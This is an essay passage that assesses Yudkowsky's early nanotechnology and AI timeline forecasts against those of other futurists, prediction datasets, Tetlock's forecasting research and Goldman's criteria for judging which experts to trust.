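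If the critic checks all five and reports that every one failed, the ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and her suspicion rises to 88%. The same failed forecast can be almost no evidence or part of a strong case, depending on what the critic says about the other four. In practice a person's forecasts are related, as Yudkowsky's were, which weakens the evidence from five failures.

### What other people were predicting

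Yudkowsky's forecast for nanotechnology was close to that of Eric Drexler, the leading authority. In a 1993 prediction to *Wired*, recorded by Elon University, Drexler said that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", when devices would shrink to the size of molecules and a million of the supercomputers of the day could fit in a pocket. That prediction was about computer parts, a narrower subject than machines that can build almost anything, but Drexler gave the same year for nanotechnology itself in the 1995 *Wired* article that Yudkowsky started from. Yudkowsky imagined that Drexler would draw "a similar curve" to his own, which had its midpoint at 2012.

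His date was thus three years earlier than Drexler's, and five years earlier once he moved his midpoint to 2010. That is a small difference for a forecast ten or fifteen years out. Plenty of Extropians who had read Drexler might have given the same date, which brings the ratio for it down towards 1. His mistake was mostly to trust Drexler's estimate, when Drexler had done the most to promote nanotechnology.

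The forecasts of AI varied more.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, 1960s | "More probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | Failed |
| Hans Moravec, 1974 | Enough computing power for human-level AI in about ten years, given an effort like the Apollo programme | Nobody made the effort |
| Moravec, 1980s | The same power in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 | Arrived before 2020, on his estimate of the brain at the time |
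| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
| Ray Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test, by passing for a person in conversation, by 2029 | The deadline is still ahead |
| Kurzweil | The Singularity in the mid-2040s | Still open |

In his NASA symposium paper, available online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising it within thirty years. Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought machine minds would arrive only after computers had become much more powerful than brains. Yudkowsky allowed no time for this delay when he calculated 2021.

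Vinge also told readers what would count against him, by describing what they would see if the Singularity was never going to happen. Single neurons might turn out to do far more computing than most researchers believed, which could leave the computers of 1993 ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Progress in hardware would then level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work. Vinge described these signs even though he was hardly a cautious writer, and in the same paper he argued that if the Singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it.

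Moravec's dates moved in the opposite direction from Yudkowsky's. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled estimating in the early 1970s that the brain performs about a trillion operations a second. He thought an effort on the scale of Apollo could produce a computer that fast in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he saw that nobody would pay for this, so he assumed an effort like that of the weapons laboratories and a wait of twenty years. By the mid-1980s he had given up on that too, and he estimated when an ordinary computer would have the necessary power. His date had moved from about 1984 to about 2000, and then to 2020 or 2030.

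Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power from one trillion operations a second to ten trillion, and later to a hundred trillion, after comparing the retina with working computer vision programs. Yudkowsky cut his own estimate by a factor of at least a thousand in 2001, with no working program to compare it with. Moravec spent those decades trying to make robots see and kept finding it harder than he thought. In 2004 he said the vehicles his company was building had "about the brainpower of a guppy". His account also supports the kinder reading of his 1988 book, that he was projecting computing power and not the year when somebody would build a mind. But he does seem to have expected machines to surpass people in every important way within about fifty years of the book.

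*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the tradition Kurzweil belongs to to the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and decided that human thought was accelerating in the same way. In 1909 Adams predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Yudkowsky's dates of 2020 and 2021 were ordinary among these forecasters, and both fell inside Vinge's window. His 2001 estimate that his institute would get there in about 2008 or 2010 was unusual. Moravec had wanted an Apollo programme for a ten-year project, while Yudkowsky thought a small private team could do it in seven to nine years.

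He had also settled on 2008 before he had the reasons he later gave for it. In October 1997, at eighteen, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that 2008 was the most probable year, using what he called his "oddest calculating method yet". He believed that between 1980 and 1995 the expected date of the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2020, or one year earlier every year. In 1995 the date was 25 years away. If the trend continued, the wait would shrink by two years each year and end after twelve and a half years, in about 2008. He found this "strangely compelling, perhaps because it sounds so meta".

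Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that, as far as he could see, the Singularity always stayed about twenty to thirty years away. He asked for evidence of what anyone had predicted in 1980.

In 1999 Yudkowsky, partly joking, set his hoped-for scenario in January 2008. In 2001 he estimated 2008 or 2010, on the grounds that he had worked out how to build the AI. He reached nearly the same year by three unrelated routes. He may have had good reasons the third time, but it looks as though he already had the date in mind.

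His confidence grew over the same period. His January 1999 range was wider than Vinge's window, but his 2001 range was ten years narrower than Vinge's. The 2001 forecast therefore best supports a charge of unusual overconfidence. If 50% of people who stay overconfident would have made that forecast, but only 20% of those who reform, the likelihood ratio is 2.5. A reader who initially saw a 50% chance that he stayed overconfident would then raise it to 71%.

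### Ninety-five predictions of AI

Finney's impression held up fairly well when researchers collected the data. Yudkowsky's own institute had Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter search the literature back to 1950 for predictions about AI. They found 257, of which 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed them in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year, taking the middle of any range. By that rule, Yudkowsky's range of 2005–2020 becomes 2012, eleven years after he made the prediction.

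In 34 of the 95 predictions, the predicted date was 16 to 25 years away. Otherwise the predictors commonly disagreed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only twelve of those had a date within five years of the predictor's expected death.

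The paper became known for another result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this was a mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained, the spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. The two men had apparently used a column that recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were each in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was an error, and Armstrong redid the comparison with four groups:

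| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups compared are small, but the people trying to build human-level AI were the most likely to expect it within 25 years. Yudkowsky was one of those people and also a futurist, so his optimism was normal for people like him, though that does not show that the group forecast well. In a review updated in 2016, Open Philanthropy repeated Katja Grace's explanation that optimists are more likely to enter the field and that people publish predictions of short timelines more often than long ones.

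AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* supports the second half of this. AI Impacts removed duplicates and doubtful entries and added a few missing ones, leaving 65 predictions. It compared these with surveys, whose respondents were asked for predictions rather than volunteering them. The surveys' predicted dates were about ten years later, though the comparison is rough. Anyone who judges forecasters by their published predictions is mostly looking at people who had something exciting to say.

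AI Impacts also found almost no correlation between a person's age and how soon they expected AI (r = −0.017), although its dataset probably includes very few people as young as Yudkowsky was when he made his forecasts. His defenders often explain his early dates by his youth. Being young may have made him more confident or more likely to publish, but there is no sign that youth alone accounts for the dates. The eight futurists who made predictions before 2000 gave a median date of 2031. Yudkowsky's forecast of 2020 was about ten years earlier than that, and his forecast of 2008 or 2010 was more than twenty years earlier.

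Only fifteen of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012, which points to another kind of selection. A prediction of AI by a certain year can't fail until that year arrives, so the people who gave early dates are always the first to be proved wrong. Suppose that in 2001 one person says 2010 and another says 2100, and that human-level AI arrives in 2030. The first is off by twenty years and the second by seventy, but critics could mock the first for two decades before anyone had grounds to criticise the second. For this reason, it is somewhat unfair to judge Yudkowsky by his record on AI, but not by his record on nanotechnology, because every year without nanotechnology makes later forecasts look better.

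Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind, a large amount of ordinary work, from insight, a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take but bad at predicting when an insight will come, which is why mathematicians rarely say when they expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from the nineteenth century. Forecasts of AI that depend on insight should therefore have much wider ranges. Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast depended almost completely on insight, yet he narrowed his range that year.

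A much larger study suggests that Yudkowsky would have done better to stay with trends. Mullins and colleagues checked 435 old long-range technology forecasts and found that those based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. Yudkowsky had set aside a graph that pointed to 2035 for nanotechnology, and later his own hardware trend, which pointed to 2021 for AI. Both times the trend was more accurate than his judgment, even though the reasoning behind the 2021 date was poor.

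### Whether good forecasters stay good

Yudkowsky's early forecasts bear on his later judgment only if a person's accuracy tends to last. The best-known evidence on this comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covered 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Over about twenty years they gave more than 80,000 probability estimates. A typical question had three possible answers, for example that a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. On average the experts did no better than someone who assigned each answer a one-third probability.

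Among the forecasters Tetlock studied, accuracy depended more on how they thought than on their credentials or politics. He borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's names for two types. Hedgehogs explain most things by one big idea, while foxes use many small ones and are quicker to doubt themselves. The foxes were more accurate, and the hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own subjects. The Yudkowsky of 2000, who had one idea about intelligence and derived a plan for the world from it, looks very much like a hedgehog.

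Tetlock also asked the experts about forecasts that had failed. Many said they had been almost right, or right about everything except the timing. People who defend Yudkowsky's early dates sometimes say the same. This defense can be true, but experts use it so readily that it is weak without other evidence.

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later ran the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. The questions were about world politics, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date. The researchers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. In the simplest version, a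 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

The same people tended to do well throughout. They scored higher on intelligence tests, knew more about politics, were more open-minded and changed their forecasts more often. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner put the correlation between a person's accuracy in one year and the next at about 0.65. About 70% of those in the top 2% were still there a year later.

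This supports using track records. If someone's accuracy is two standard deviations below average one year, a correlation of 0.65 makes the best guess for the next year 1.3 standard deviations below average. Their accuracy will probably still be poor, but less so, because part of any very bad result is bad luck.

It's much harder to say what a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 implies after twenty years. If people's skill never changes and only luck keeps the correlation below 1, it will still be 0.65 after two decades. If luck plays no part and skill drifts that much each year, the correlation after twenty years will be 0.65²⁰, or about 0.0002. The truth is surely somewhere in between, but a study lasting a few years can't show where.

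The tournament's forecasters were also adults, most well past twenty, who had volunteered to be scored. Nearly all of their questions had a clear answer within a year. Yudkowsky was predicting technologies that didn't exist, over ten or twenty years, and he made only a handful of forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala list the conditions under which experts usually do well, and the most important is quick feedback. Someone who predicts nanotechnology by 2010 waits a decade to find out he is wrong. He gets almost no practice, so he may not improve much, and outsiders can hardly tell whether he has.

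People can improve, though. In the tournament, about an hour of training in probability made forecasters roughly 10% more accurate over the following year. A fair reading of this research is that a person's past accuracy helps predict their later accuracy, especially on similar questions in the near future, and that nobody has measured how much a few forecasts at twenty reveal about judgment at forty-seven.

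### Which experts to trust

Most people who read Yudkowsky can't check his technical claims, and they can find well-qualified people who disagree with him. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use in this situation: the arguments the experts give, whether other experts agree, what people who are able to judge experts think of them (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

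Goldman didn't expect laypeople to follow every argument, but they can often notice whether one expert answers the other's objections, and how well. This test favours people who debate often and write fluently. Yudkowsky does both, and he also did both in 2000, when he was wrong.

Agreement among experts counts only if they reached their views at least partly on their own. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. If a follower would agree with the guru whether or not he was right, the likelihood ratio for the follower's agreement is 1, and a thousand such followers add no evidence. Many people who share Yudkowsky's fears learned them from him. They don't follow him blindly, and some have checked his arguments carefully, but a hundred of them count for less than a hundred independent opinions.

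Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, is also very worried, though he came to the subject by a different route. Fisher and Severini report that he attributes the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and has put his own worry down to being "mildly depressed". If he is right, his agreement with Yudkowsky is weaker evidence than his expertise would suggest. Yudkowsky's lack of credentials is also weaker evidence against him than it might seem, because detailed knowledge of current AI systems doesn't settle how systems that are much more capable would behave.

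Both AI company executives and Yudkowsky have obvious interests. The executives have money at stake, and he leads an institute whose donors share his fears. His early forecasts may also have been wishful thinking, because he badly wanted a Singularity and predicted one soon. But he dreaded nanotechnology and still gave it a date that was much too early, so his present view may not be more trustworthy just because he doesn't want the outcome he now predicts.

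Goldman thought track records may be the best evidence a layperson has. He used the example of an eclipse to answer the objection that laypeople can't tell whether an expert's past claims were right. Only an astronomer can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in the next century, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. Similarly, disputing Yudkowsky's date for nanotechnology took some expertise in 1999, but by 2011 anyone could see that it was wrong.

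Yudkowsky's main claim today is that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and if he is right, nobody will survive to credit him for it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he argues that a good futurist should be able to pick out a few narrow things that are predictable and leave the rest alone. He thinks the eventual arrival of human-level AI is predictable but its timing isn't. He points out that people were still saying aeroplanes and nuclear weapons were fifty years away shortly before the first ones were built. The distinction is sensible, but a layperson still needs a reason to believe that he can tell which things are predictable, since in 2001 he thought the timing was predictable too.

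A reader can look at smaller claims that will have clear answers soon, and ask his critics for such claims too. Suppose he gave 90% to each of ten separate claims about AI in the next year, and that after the early misses she thought he was 60% likely to be overconfident. If nine claims came true, she could lower that figure to about 14%, and if six came true, she should raise it to 97%. Both figures use the earlier assumption that an overconfident forecaster's 90% claims come true only 60% of the time. She would learn far more about his present calibration from either result than from the forecasts of 1999 to 2001, but she would still have to decide how far skill at one-year questions carries over to a question about human extinction.
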